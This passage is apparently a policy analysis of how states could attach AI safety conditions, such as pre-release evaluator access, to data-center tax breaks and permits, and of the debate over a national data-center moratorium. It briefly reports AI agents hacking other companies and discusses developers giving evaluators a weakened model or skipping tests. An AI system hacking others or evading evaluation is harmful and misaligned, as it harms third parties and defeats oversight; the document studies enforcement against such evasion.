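In November, an ABC News poll found that about three-quarters of voters in House races opposed new data centers in their communities, and about six in ten said AI was bad for society (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*). In late 2025, an Ipsos survey found that nearly half of Americans opposed a new data center (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*). The two polls surveyed different groups, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that opposition rose.

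Local ballot results also went against the industry, although the counts differ. In one count, the industry lost on 40 of 41 measures, including some where voters rejected proposals that favored data centers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* cites a separate count of 39 measures that voters approved to restrict data centers.

The governors' races may matter more to a state-level condition. Gil reports in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that Democrats won at least 22 of the 36 races and took Texas and Georgia from the Republicans. The winners in those two states, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, have called for a pause on data-center development. Hinojosa made the issue central to her campaign and won by seven points. Bass reports that the Democratic victories could bring stricter scrutiny to half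 of the AI data-center capacity proposed in the United States.

If Texas paused construction, a company negotiating in Ohio would have one fewer place to build, so Ohio could ask for more. But companies would not be negotiating in Texas, so any safety condition there would have to wait until the pause ended.

Stronger opposition helps AI safety advocates only if the advocates can influence what officials ask for. A neighbor who objects to noise won't support a data center because an evaluator gets a month of access to its models. If the builder can win over the neighbors with quieter fans, it has no reason to offer anything on AI safety. Advocates would need officials or residents' groups to add a safety condition to their own already long lists of demands.

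### How companies resist

Opponents often warn that investment will leave. When New York paused permits for large data centers in July 2026, the acting head of the Long Island Association, a business group, said investment would "locate elsewhere" (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). The president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union attacked the pause as a job-killer. Union support can be especially useful to a builder because a Democratic governor can't easily dismiss it as corporate lobbying.

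Officials can test these warnings by asking whether the company has another site, when that site will get power, and what terms the other state has offered. A state could also extend the Texas disclosure rule by making applicants for a tax exemption disclose their sites in other states, under a confidentiality agreement.

Companies also lobby for benefits without the conditions. In its October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). That federal credit would reduce a state's leverage, because the company would depend less on the state's exemption.

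Relationships with individual politicians are less reliable. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Texas Governor Greg Abbott about its commitment to responsible construction, and Abbott lost to Hinojosa three months later. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had also held discussions with dozens of lawmakers and candidates while the company was writing new policy proposals, Hindustan Times reports. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds data centers, spent hundreds of millions of dollars to help elect Republicans, according to Gil, but the party lost both chambers of Congress.

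OpenAI has resisted terms similar to those in a safety condition. It opposed California's SB 1047, which included outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols before deployment, and lobbied the governor to veto it, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. The company later proposed auditing regimes in a paper on industrial policy. It may have changed its mind, or it may prefer a federal audit it can help design to a state's version. Either way, advocates should ask a company for exact wording before they count it as a supporter.

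A few million dollars in legal fees might postpone a condition that would cost a company hundreds of millions. Colorado backed down after xAI sued, which probably encouraged other companies to sue.

Companies also offer host communities things they care about more. In Effingham County, OpenAI agreed to grant $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 pupils in the county. In Pike County, Ohio, where families wanted help with childcare, OpenAI and the builder SB Energy jointly pledged $6 million, InfoCom reports. OpenAI also expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones.

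These benefits are real, and the grants are tiny compared with the cost of a campus. The school-meals grant is 0.016% of a $30 billion campus budget. A county commissioner who can announce free lunches for every child has little reason to insist on a month of model testing that no voter will see.

In an earlier infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI proposed that states create "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and that local communities receive a share of the computing power in return, according to DatacenterDynamics. The company has therefore accepted the principle of trading something an AI business supplies for faster approval. A safety condition would replace the share of computing power with evaluators' access to models.

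### OpenAI's compact, and the federal one

On November 5, 2026, two days after the elections, OpenAI published two documents. The *National Community Compact* lists OpenAI's own commitments to host communities. The *Compute Campus Policy Blueprint* asks governments to impose similar rules on the whole industry. OpenAI said it had planned the announcement before the election results.

Under the compact, OpenAI will pay for all the electricity its campuses use and the infrastructure needed to supply it, and will provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, in case a project shrinks or fails. Each campus will have its own published agreement, a water plan and a named contact for residents. OpenAI will report every year on topics including water, electricity and hiring. It will stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials, but will still seek "narrow protections" for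 security information and trade secrets (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, as The Indian Express points out. It wouldn't apply to the one-gigawatt campus if OpenAI were the AI developer there. The same limit would seriously weaken a safety term in the compact, since OpenAI trains models on other companies' sites.

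None of the press accounts mentions a term on how OpenAI secures, tests or releases its models. Nine of them list commitments or proposals on electricity, water, noise, jobs, secrecy and community spending. The accounts are summaries, so they could have missed a minor clause. But the summary attached to OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* gives the aims as protecting local resources, creating jobs and guiding responsible infrastructure development.

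Gil reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on election night that keeping people in control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress." Advocates could reasonably ask him why the company's terms for building data centers don't mention human control.

The federal government's data-center agreements with companies also leave out its terms on AI models. In February 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a compact under which data centers would not raise household electricity prices, strain water supplies or undermine the grid, and the companies driving demand would pay for new infrastructure, according to CNA. OpenAI and other large companies later signed a legally nonbinding White House pledge on the costs of new data centers, according to Shapero in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*. The White House put its terms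 on AI models in a separate document, the September accord, so a company that neglects those terms risks nothing under its data-center agreement.

Companies have quickly matched one another's promises on electricity costs. Anthropic promised in February to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centers. On the day OpenAI published its compact, Google pledged to pay the full electricity costs of a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, Deutscher reports. A promise is less likely to put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors make it too. Voters and regulators in many places were also demanding these promises. Far fewer people are asking host communities to demand tests of AI models.

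Advocates can use one proposal in OpenAI's blueprint. According to InfoCom, OpenAI recommends that states and local governments offering tax incentives publish the terms, require measurable commitments and recover the benefits if a builder breaks its obligations. A safety condition has the same structure. OpenAI could still argue that model testing doesn't belong among the commitments, but it would have trouble objecting to conditional incentives in principle.

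A cautious advocate might start with an agreement for a single campus. OpenAI already lets the federal testing center examine models before release, so the advocate could ask it to promise in writing to give the center the same access to any frontier model trained at that site. The promise would be a small burden on OpenAI as long as it meant to keep allowing the tests. If OpenAI stopped, the community, and possibly a court, could cite the written promise.

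## Binding the company that trains the model, and enforcing the condition

A written promise from an AI developer binds that developer, but at the one-gigawatt campus the builder signs with the state, and the developer is two contracts away. A condition works only if it commits the developer, the state can discover a breach, and the penalty exceeds the gain from a breach. States have had trouble meeting these requirements even for simple promises about jobs.

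### From the builder to the AI developer

Suppose the builder promises the state that an outside evaluator will test every frontier model trained at the campus before release. The builder leases the buildings to the cloud company, and the lease covers rent, power and repairs. The cloud company rents computing to the AI developer under a contract that covers price and reliability. Neither contract mentions evaluations, and the developer releases an untested model.

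A contract generally binds only the companies that agree to it, so the state can accuse only the builder of breaking it. The builder never had the model, so it couldn't have handed it over. The state could cancel the builder's tax exemption, but by then the builder has already bought its steel and cooling equipment. The cloud company keeps its own exemption on the chips, and the AI developer loses nothing.

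Existing tax rules can fail to cover the AI developer. Texas registers a data center's owner, operator and occupant separately, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*. The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines the occupant as the company that contracts to place and use equipment in the building. At the one-gigawatt campus, that would be the cloud company. The AI developer places no equipment there, so, as in Illinois, the rules would not cover it.

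### Ways to reach the developer

The most direct solution is for the AI developer to sign the agreement with the state. The state can then sue the developer directly, or ask a court to order the developer to give an evaluator access. This is easy when the developer also runs the data center. At the one-gigawatt campus, the developer may still be unknown when the builder applies, and the cloud company may replace that developer a few years later. The state could instead ask a developer to sign before its first training run, and forbid the cloud company to start the run without that signature.

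A *flow-down clause* requires the builder to impose its own duty on its tenants and their customers. Virginia already uses one for its sales-tax exemption. In the Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a template for data centers that lease out space, each tenant signs a certificate promising to comply "as if it were an original signatory." A subtenant can join by signing a similar document. CoreSite, for example, tells customers at its Reston data centers to sign the certificate if they want the exemption.

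Two features of the template would be useful in a safety condition. First, it lets the state enforce repayment directly against a tenant. Without that right, the state would have to rely on the cloud company to sue the AI developer, which may be the cloud company's biggest customer. Second, under the template, later changes to the exemption statute also amend the agreement. A legislature could add a safety condition without renegotiating every deal, though companies might still argue that the change goes beyond what they accepted.

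The template covers only companies entitled to occupy part of the data center, so it would not cover an AI developer that rents computing there over the internet. The clause should cover anyone who uses computing at the site to train a frontier model.

In Virginia, if the companies at a data center together miss the targets for jobs and investment, each must repay its tax savings, even a tenant that did everything it had expected to do. Texas likewise revokes every company's registration. Shared liability gives companies a reason to watch one another, but a bank with servers at the campus can't supervise an AI developer. If a developer breaches a safety term, the state should recover only the tax saved on the chips that developer used.

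An annual tenant certificate is cheaper to run. Each year the cloud company would list the customers that trained frontier models at the campus and attach a signed statement from each customer that it had kept the safety terms. This works well when customers come and go, and lying to a tax agency can be a crime. But the state would learn about problems late. Under Virginia's template, a report is due each October for the year that ended in June. On that schedule, a model released untested in July 2027 would first appear in a report due in October 2028. With a one-page certificate before each release, the state would find out much sooner.

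A state could also limit the exemption to campuses whose AI developers are in good standing under a state safety law. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Gluck. A revenue official could easily check that list. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so a listed developer may still have broken its safety framework. "Good standing" should therefore also mean that the developer has no unresolved finding of a violation, although even this would not give evaluators a right of access.

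At the one-gigawatt campus, the state could combine these methods. The cloud company would sign the main agreement when it applied for the exemption on its chips. Each AI developer would sign a short agreement with the state before training, and the revenue department would check each developer's standing every year.

### Models that leave the campus

The developer can also take an unfinished model to another state. Suppose it trains a model at the campus for three months, moves it to a data center in another state for a fourth month of training, and releases it from there. An evaluator who tested the model as it left the campus would not have tested the released version, which may have gained new skills in the last month.

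Drafters should therefore separate duties attached to the site from duties attached to the company. The duties to provide guards and network security, report thefts and undergo a security audit attach to the site. They protect whatever is in the buildings and stop applying to a model once it has left. The duty to give evaluators access has to attach to the company. If part of a model's training takes place on the campus, the developer should promise to submit to evaluators the version it intends to release, wherever the training is finished.

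A contract can impose that duty because it binds the developer in every state, whereas a permit is poorly suited to it because it governs what happens on one piece of land. The duty needs an end point, since developers build new models from old ones and a model released in 2032 might still be partly based on a 2028 training run at the campus. The agreement could cover any version released within, say, 18 months of the campus's last work on it. It should also require anyone who buys the unreleased weights to accept the same terms. No contract can control copies of the weights once the developer publishes them, so the evaluation has to happen before publication.

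The state would find it harder to secure copies of the weights at other sites, because a rule about buildings in other states is open to challenge on interstate commerce grounds. With less legal risk, the state could ask the developer to disclose, in confidence, where it sends unreleased weights and which security standard each site meets.

### What an inspector can check

Electricity use reveals little about whether a data center has trained a frontier model. A gigawatt can power and cool roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations, the usual legal threshold for a frontier model, in about four days. A monthly electricity bill couldn't show whether such a training run had taken place. Second-by-second readings could reveal the swings in demand that training causes, but batteries can smooth out those swings,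 and no reading identifies the customer using the chips.

Some states will have complete records of how much electricity data centers use. Virginia began taxing data-center electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, and operators that generate their own power must report how much they use (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). An auditor could use such figures to check whether a cloud company's other records were plausible.

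Those other records are much more useful because the cloud company has to track how much computing each customer uses in order to bill for it. A customer that ran 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days would have performed about 10^26 operations, so an auditor could spot a likely frontier training run without seeing the model. If the customer also trained elsewhere, the auditor would need the customer's own figures to work out the total.

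Access logs record who entered the buildings and which accounts opened the files containing the weights. An auditor could pick 20 names from the logs and check that each person had passed the required screening. Because the cloud company could alter its logs, the agreement should require it to send copies immediately to storage that it can't edit.

Documents such as the evaluator's letter can show whether the evaluator had enough time. Gluck notes that California also requires developers, by the time they release a frontier model, to publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. An auditor could compare that summary with the evaluator's own account.

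Other facts can't be established without the developer's cooperation. An evaluator has to use a model to learn what it can do, and has to know that the developer didn't supply a weaker version. One safeguard is a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. Matching hashes would show that the tested and released models were the same. But the developer would have to let someone compute the released model's hash, and even a harmless last-minute correction to the weights would keep the hashes from matching. Outsiders can hardly observe how a developer uses a model internally, so the state would depend on employees to report it.

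Few state agencies combine these skills. Even the offices in California and New York that receive developers' reports may lack them, because reading a report takes less expertise than testing a model. The revenue department should decide only whether the required documents have arrived. An approved evaluator can test the models, and a security auditor can inspect the campus. Counties are in a worse position. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that communities can't effectively verify AI companies' voluntary pledges, which concern more familiar matters than AI safety, such as electricity prices.

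### When each penalty has force

A permit gives officials the most leverage before construction. They are unlikely to revoke the permit for a campus that is already operating, but they keep some leverage if the builder plans several buildings and needs a new permit for each.

A tax exemption gives the state leverage each time the cloud company buys equipment. Virginia's exemption covers replacements and runs until at least 2035, and companies there reported $33.2 billion in exempt purchases in fiscal year 2025, according to Wingfield. In Washington State, replacement equipment at existing data centers no longer qualifies, so the threat of losing the exemption is weaker.

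The terms of the agreement can undo this advantage. Virginia's template sets a date by which companies must meet their targets. They keep filing annual reports afterward, but the state may not use the information in them to revoke or change the exemption. If a safety condition copied that rule, a developer could stop cooperating with evaluators after the date and report that it had stopped, and no company would lose the exemption. Texas audits each data center at its fifth anniversary, by which time a developer that released three frontier models a year would have released 15.

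A *clawback* makes a company repay a benefit if it breaks the terms, which gives the state leverage between chip purchases. In Texas, a company that loses its registration owes the tax on its earlier purchases, plus a penalty and interest from the date of each purchase. But a clawback recovers little from a company with no money. In 2010, Rhode Island backed a business that promised 450 jobs. The business went bankrupt two years later, and the state had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors, according to The American Prospect. Data-center companies often set up a separate subsidiary for each project, so the state should ask for a guarantee from the parent company or a bank.

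Disconnecting the campus from the grid would be the harshest penalty, but companies would rarely believe the threat. Disconnection would cut off every other customer at the site and leave the utility without a buyer for a gigawatt of power. It also wouldn't retrieve a model that the developer had already copied elsewhere. A utility could more credibly threaten not to supply the next building. Disconnection makes sense only when the campus itself endangers the grid, for example because its owner won't repair power controls that hackers have broken into.

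All these penalties come after the breach, when a dangerous model may already be public. A court order could stop the release. New York's attorney general can seek such orders for violations of the RAISE Act, according to Gluck. An agreement could give the state a similar right if the developer tried to release a model without giving evaluators access. A judge would be much more willing to issue the order against a developer that had signed the agreement.

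### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when

*chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from the breach*

Suppose a developer can avoid a delay by skipping the evaluation. The earlier estimate was that a month's delay costs it $500 million to $1 billion. At the midpoint, each day of delay costs $25 million, so avoiding a five-day delay saves $125 million.

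California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one, and a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day. Neither law requires access for evaluators, so the comparison here is only about the size of the penalties. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, a $3 million fine would cost the developer less than a three-hour delay would.

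The tax exemption is worth about $480 million a year at the one-gigawatt campus, or $2.4 billion for a full set of chips. The table shows how likely detection must be before each penalty would deter.

| Delay avoided | Gain | $3 million fine | Loss of one year's exemption | Repayment for a full set of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $125 million | Too small even at 100% | 26% | 5% |
| 30 days | $750 million | Too small even at 100% | Too small even at 100% | 31% |
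| 90 days | $2.25 billion | Too small even at 100% | Too small even at 100% | 94% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a developer has the most to gain by skipping the test when it expects the evaluator to find a serious problem that would take months to fix. Even having to repay the whole exemption might not stop it, though it would also have to consider lawsuits, its reputation and the reaction of its own staff.

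The calculation assumes that the same company gains from the breach and bears the loss. At the campus, however, the developer gains but the cloud company loses its exemption. The cloud company's contract should therefore make the developer reimburse it in full. If the contract capped that payment at $50 million, the developer would treat $50 million as the penalty.

The chance of detection also has to include the chance that officials act on what they find. If an auditor would catch 80% of breaches but the governor would cancel the exemption in only a quarter of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 20%, which is too low for the loss of one year's exemption to deter even a five-day shortcut. Officials may find a smaller, automatic penalty easier to impose. With an 80% chance of payment, the penalty would have to exceed about $31 million for each day the developer released a model early.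 The legislature could set it at $35 million a day and collect it by taking back part of the exemption, which would cover 68 days of penalties. Writing the amount into the tax statute would help, because courts often refuse to enforce contract penalties far larger than the other side's likely loss.

### The record on subsidy terms

States write clawbacks more readily than they enforce them. *Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a 2012 study by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, rated state programs. Only 14 programs disclosed which companies they had penalized and for how much, according to the study's summary, *Key Reforms*. The study is old, but most states with data-center incentives still don't disclose which companies benefit, according to research cited by Government Technology. The political scientists Jensen and Thrall doubt that clawbacks achieve much without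 strong transparency rules, since outsiders can't press a state to enforce terms they can't see.

Texas has only begun to check whether data centers meet the conditions of their tax breaks. Its auditors found six in breach: at least four had created too few jobs, one was too small, and one reported that its required power agreement had fallen through, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). All six must repay the tax they saved, so the state does act on the breaches it finds. But most of its data centers are too new to have been audited, and it expects to certify ten more every month.

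Washington State's tax exemption for data centers is a clear failure. JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016), a review by the legislature's audit committee, describes the 2010 law, which required each data center to create 35 well-paid jobs and made companies that fell short repay the tax. An investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times found that legislators began weakening these terms a month after passing them. The changes let small data centers qualify with fewer jobs and allowed an owner and its tenant to both claim the exemption even if only one of them had hired anyone.

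State law also kept each site's job figures secret. The revenue department's public report for 2022 credited the exemption's 22 recipients with 108,320 jobs, because it counted everyone they employed in the state, including all 70,379 of Microsoft's workers. Microsoft told the reporters that 417 people worked in its Washington data centers. The department had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients but wouldn't say whether any had fallen short. By 2024 the legislature's auditors had published one review in 14 years. Enforcement of a safety condition could weaken in the same way, and fewer people might notice, because a missed evaluation is less visible than a data center with few workers.

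Maryland's experience with Under Armour shows that a state can recover incentive money when the repayment formula is simple. The state gave the clothing company $2 million for creating jobs, and the company fell 344 jobs short. At $4,000 per missing job, it owed $1,376,000. It had paid $1,264,000 under an earlier clawback in 2022, and the state collected the remaining $112,000 in 2025, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce. The formula let the state hold the company to its commitment without ruining it. A fixed repayment for each day of missing access would work similarly, though proving a missing day is harder than counting employees.

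The CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, is a test on a larger scale. The government had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. NIST explains that the government pays companies as they complete agreed milestones and can suspend payment if they break the terms. Suspending payment is much easier than recovering money already paid.

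Companies had completed every required milestone on time by April 2026 but were behind on some others, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. That record is weaker than it sounds because the Commerce Department had amended the awards of 14 companies, including changes to milestones, workforce activities and profit-sharing, among other things, Manufacturing Dive reports. Auditors also found that the department lacked documented procedures for monitoring fraud risks after making an award, according to MeriTalk.

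A safety condition should be in the statute, because an agency that negotiates a term can usually negotiate it away. In August 2025, after a change of government, the Trump administration took a stake in Intel and released it from the milestones in its CHIPS Act award. It also dropped most workforce requirements except those mandated by law, according to *Intel amends funding agreement with US government, receives $5.7 billion disbursement*. Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks or expand in certain countries, The Star's *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department, gets $5.7 billion* (2025) reports. Congress had written limits on buybacks and foreign expansion into the CHIPS Act itself.

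### A checklist

| Question | Enforceable condition | Symbolic condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise? | The AI developer, before training starts | Only the builder |
| What is the duty? | Give an approved evaluator full access for 30 days before release | "Follow best practices" |
| Which models does it cover? | Any version trained partly at the campus, wherever the developer finishes it | Models kept at the campus |
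| Who checks? | An evaluator and an auditor who report directly to the state | The developer |
| When do they check? | Before each release, and every year | Once, after five years |
| What does a breach cost? | More than it gains, allowing for the chance of detection | A small fine, or an amount to be decided later |
| Who pays? | The cloud company, with full reimbursement from the developer | A builder that has finished its purchases |
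| Who can waive the penalty? | Only the legislature, or an agency that publishes its reasons | Any official who prefers not to act |
| What can the public see? | The developer's name, the evaluation dates and any penalties | Nothing, because of tax secrecy |

Few conditions will meet every standard in the middle column. The most important standards are the developer's signature and a serious penalty. Without the signature, the state may have nobody to hold responsible, and the signature has little effect if the penalty is trivial.

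A symbolic condition can still do some good. If it requires the cloud company to name its AI developers, the state learns who trains frontier models at the data center. A public promise gives employees something specific to report if they see a developer ignore it, and gives journalists something specific to ask about. A later legislature may also find it easier to add a penalty to an existing duty than to create a new duty.

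A weak clause can also do harm. A governor could announce that a campus has met strict AI safety terms when nobody has checked, and residents might drop their objections in response. Advocates who have used their influence to get a weak clause may not get another chance until the exemption comes up for renewal. If a state will accept nothing stronger, they should at least insist that it publish the date an evaluator received each model, or disclose that no evaluator received it.

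## Choosing between conditions and opposition to the buildout

Advocates who can get only a weak safety condition might do better to oppose the data center, or to work for laws on AI developers instead. The choice depends largely on what a ban would achieve. A ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by hours or days, and a national ban has little chance of passing while Trump is president. But the threat of a ban makes companies more willing to accept conditions, so advocates of conditions benefit when others oppose data centers outright.

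### Four strategies and who holds them

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes laws on AI. More than 200 environmental groups have also called for a national halt, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which supports the idea. Some Republicans have proposed moratoriums in their own states that would also last until legislation passes. In August 2026, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, called for data-center legislation and a moratorium until it passed, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

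Other politicians would approve projects if developers accepted conditions. Before Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued his order on permits and tax exemptions, he tried to get similar standards into law. The state House voted for them 134 to 68 in June 2026, but the Senate didn't act, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). An AI safety advocate who wants conditions would be joining a strategy that Shapiro and others designed to address electricity bills and jobs.

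A third group wants laws on AI itself and regards data centers as the wrong target. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders's concern about AI safety is sincere but rejects his remedy. The left is divided over blocking construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls it "a tempting shortcut", but the magazine has also published a case for a moratorium. AI itself can also unite people across parties. Dawn reports that the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups jointly announced 34 principles on AI, covering subjects such as human control and corporate accountability.

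Finally, some opponents refuse any bargain. Groton, Connecticut, paused larger data centers for a year and later banned any above 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Some people refuse because of AI safety concerns. In March 2026, activists who fear that superintelligent AI could seize control of the world held a protest that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Someone who thinks no available test could rule out that danger has no reason to accept a data-center campus in exchange for a month of testing.

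### What the moratorium bill would do

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks able to draw at least 20 kilowatts each. The one-gigawatt campus would be 50 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

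Work could not "commence or proceed," so construction on half-finished campuses would have to stop too. The bill doesn't define upgrading. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with faster ones, existing campuses would fall behind as their hardware aged, and the moratorium would slow AI much more than a ban on new buildings alone.

Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws on three subjects:

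- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job losses.
- Any later data center would have to use union labor, take no subsidy, and avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The affected community would have the power to reject it.

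Meeting the condition therefore depends on Congress, not on any company. Like other moratoriums, it applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it gives companies a reason to lobby for new laws but not to test their models better in the meantime.

Congress would also judge whether it had met its own terms. The moratorium ends only when a new law expressly ends it, so a builder couldn't argue in court that existing laws were already good enough. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium, or set up a weak review of AI products and declare the terms met. Even with a strong review, it might have to exaggerate to make that declaration, since no law can ensure that a data center never adds to climate change or that no one ever loses a job to AI.

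The bill's federal approval requirement is much stricter than the request for the one-gigawatt campus, under which a developer could still release a model against the evaluators' advice. But it wouldn't cover models used only internally. It is also extremely broad, applying to "artificial intelligence products" of every kind, not just frontier models.

By ending subsidies, the bill would probably also remove one source of leverage, the state sales-tax exemption. But it would give communities much more leverage than they have now. A town that currently has to approve a by-right project could refuse it, or ask for almost anything in return for approval.

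To keep builders from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the ban would cover allies as well as China. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

Sanders has shifted his emphasis toward safety. In February 2026, his *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* began with land, water and electricity before turning to wider concerns about AI. A month later, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." A reader defending the bill in a reply to Asterisk pointed to this change and to the export controls that depend on safety laws.

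The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Democrats have won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. Even if every one of them voted for a moratorium, they would be 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Many might not vote for it. When reporters asked the party's likely presidential candidates about Sanders's pause, they avoided a direct answer (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

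The Senate seems more interested in setting terms for construction. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct FERC to protect ratepayers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had yet to consider amendments, which gave advocates an opening to propose a safety term.

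### The case for opposition

Anyone can check whether a company is obeying a ban on new data centers, because a one-gigawatt campus under construction is visible to neighbors and in satellite images. Checking compliance with safety conditions may require reading access logs or determining whether the developer gave evaluators a weakened model. A ban on upgrades to existing data centers would be harder to police than a ban on new ones, because new chips arrive in ordinary trucks.

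A ban also lets people agree on a demand without agreeing on the reason for it. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* describes suburban homeowners in Missouri, teenagers and their parents in Georgia, and conservative farmers in Michigan, all fighting data centers. The farmers' opposition helps people who worry about superintelligence, even if the farmers don't share that worry. In a July poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Truth on the Market. A condition such as 30 days of evaluator access seems unlikely to draw a crowd to a zoning meeting.

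The magazine's main argument is that a moratorium would give the public bargaining power. It calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Companies want to build quickly, so people who can stop them can demand something in return. The AI Now Institute argues that one town can't bargain well alone, because the builder can move its project to a place with weaker rules. A national moratorium would prevent the builder from moving the project elsewhere in the country.

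Even people who don't want a moratorium can use the threat of one. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has warned that the White House is taking a risk by relying on limited rules. "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

So far, though, the threat has mostly produced promises about electricity. In July 2026 Trump expanded a nonbinding pledge to protect households from higher bills, and the White House said 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, according to AP's *Trump Expands a Voluntary Pledge to Protect Consumers From High Utility Bills* (2026). The White House accord of September does concern AI models. But the administration was then under scrutiny because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies,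 according to Rozen and Holland's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). Those incidents probably did more to bring about the accord than any zoning fight. Opponents of data centers have leverage, but most have used it to ask for things other than AI safety.

### The case against opposition

Andy Masley, a writer known for disputing claims about the environmental damage data centers do, also worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He suspects the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he calls his views on it speculative.

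He argues that most opponents object to the buildings. When a Heatmap poll let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, very few gave a reason that an AI safety advocate would recognize as their own. Any alliance between the two groups may also be short-lived. Understanding AI points out that activists may lose interest in AI after they stop a data center in their own neighborhood. Some AI safety advocates also think the complaints about water are greatly exaggerated.

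Masley also thinks bans mostly move data centers elsewhere, because training needs little more than power and empty land. He estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local fight that has blocked one. Opponents mainly stop data centers that run finished models for customers. AI then becomes slower and more expensive for the public, while developers keep training more powerful models. But a developer that can't get enough computing for its customers might take some from training, or earn less and have less to spend on training.

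Masley's third worry is that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for frontier models, and that a politician who had voted for a moratorium could claim to have dealt with the problem. In Illinois, the governor who paused the state's tax agreements for data centers also signed its audit law for AI developers. This is only weak evidence against Masley's worry, because pausing a tax break is a smaller step than banning construction.

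Sanders's bill has also started an argument among people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. The critics among them fear that the bill ties their cause to left-wing politics and poor environmental arguments, and that opponents could use this association against better bills. They add that developers would spend a pause improving their methods on the chips they already have, and could advance very quickly once construction resumed. Some would prefer an international treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors checking data centers.

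Defenders of a ban reply that if every country stopped building data centers, the race to build superintelligence would slow considerably. They also expect a ban to slow how quickly AI methods improve, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. One critic would most like the bill to fail but get politicians used to discussing a pause.

Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, so his objections apply mainly to state and local bans. Sanders's bill combines a national moratorium with export controls, although its controls don't single out China as Masley's would.

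### How much time a ban buys

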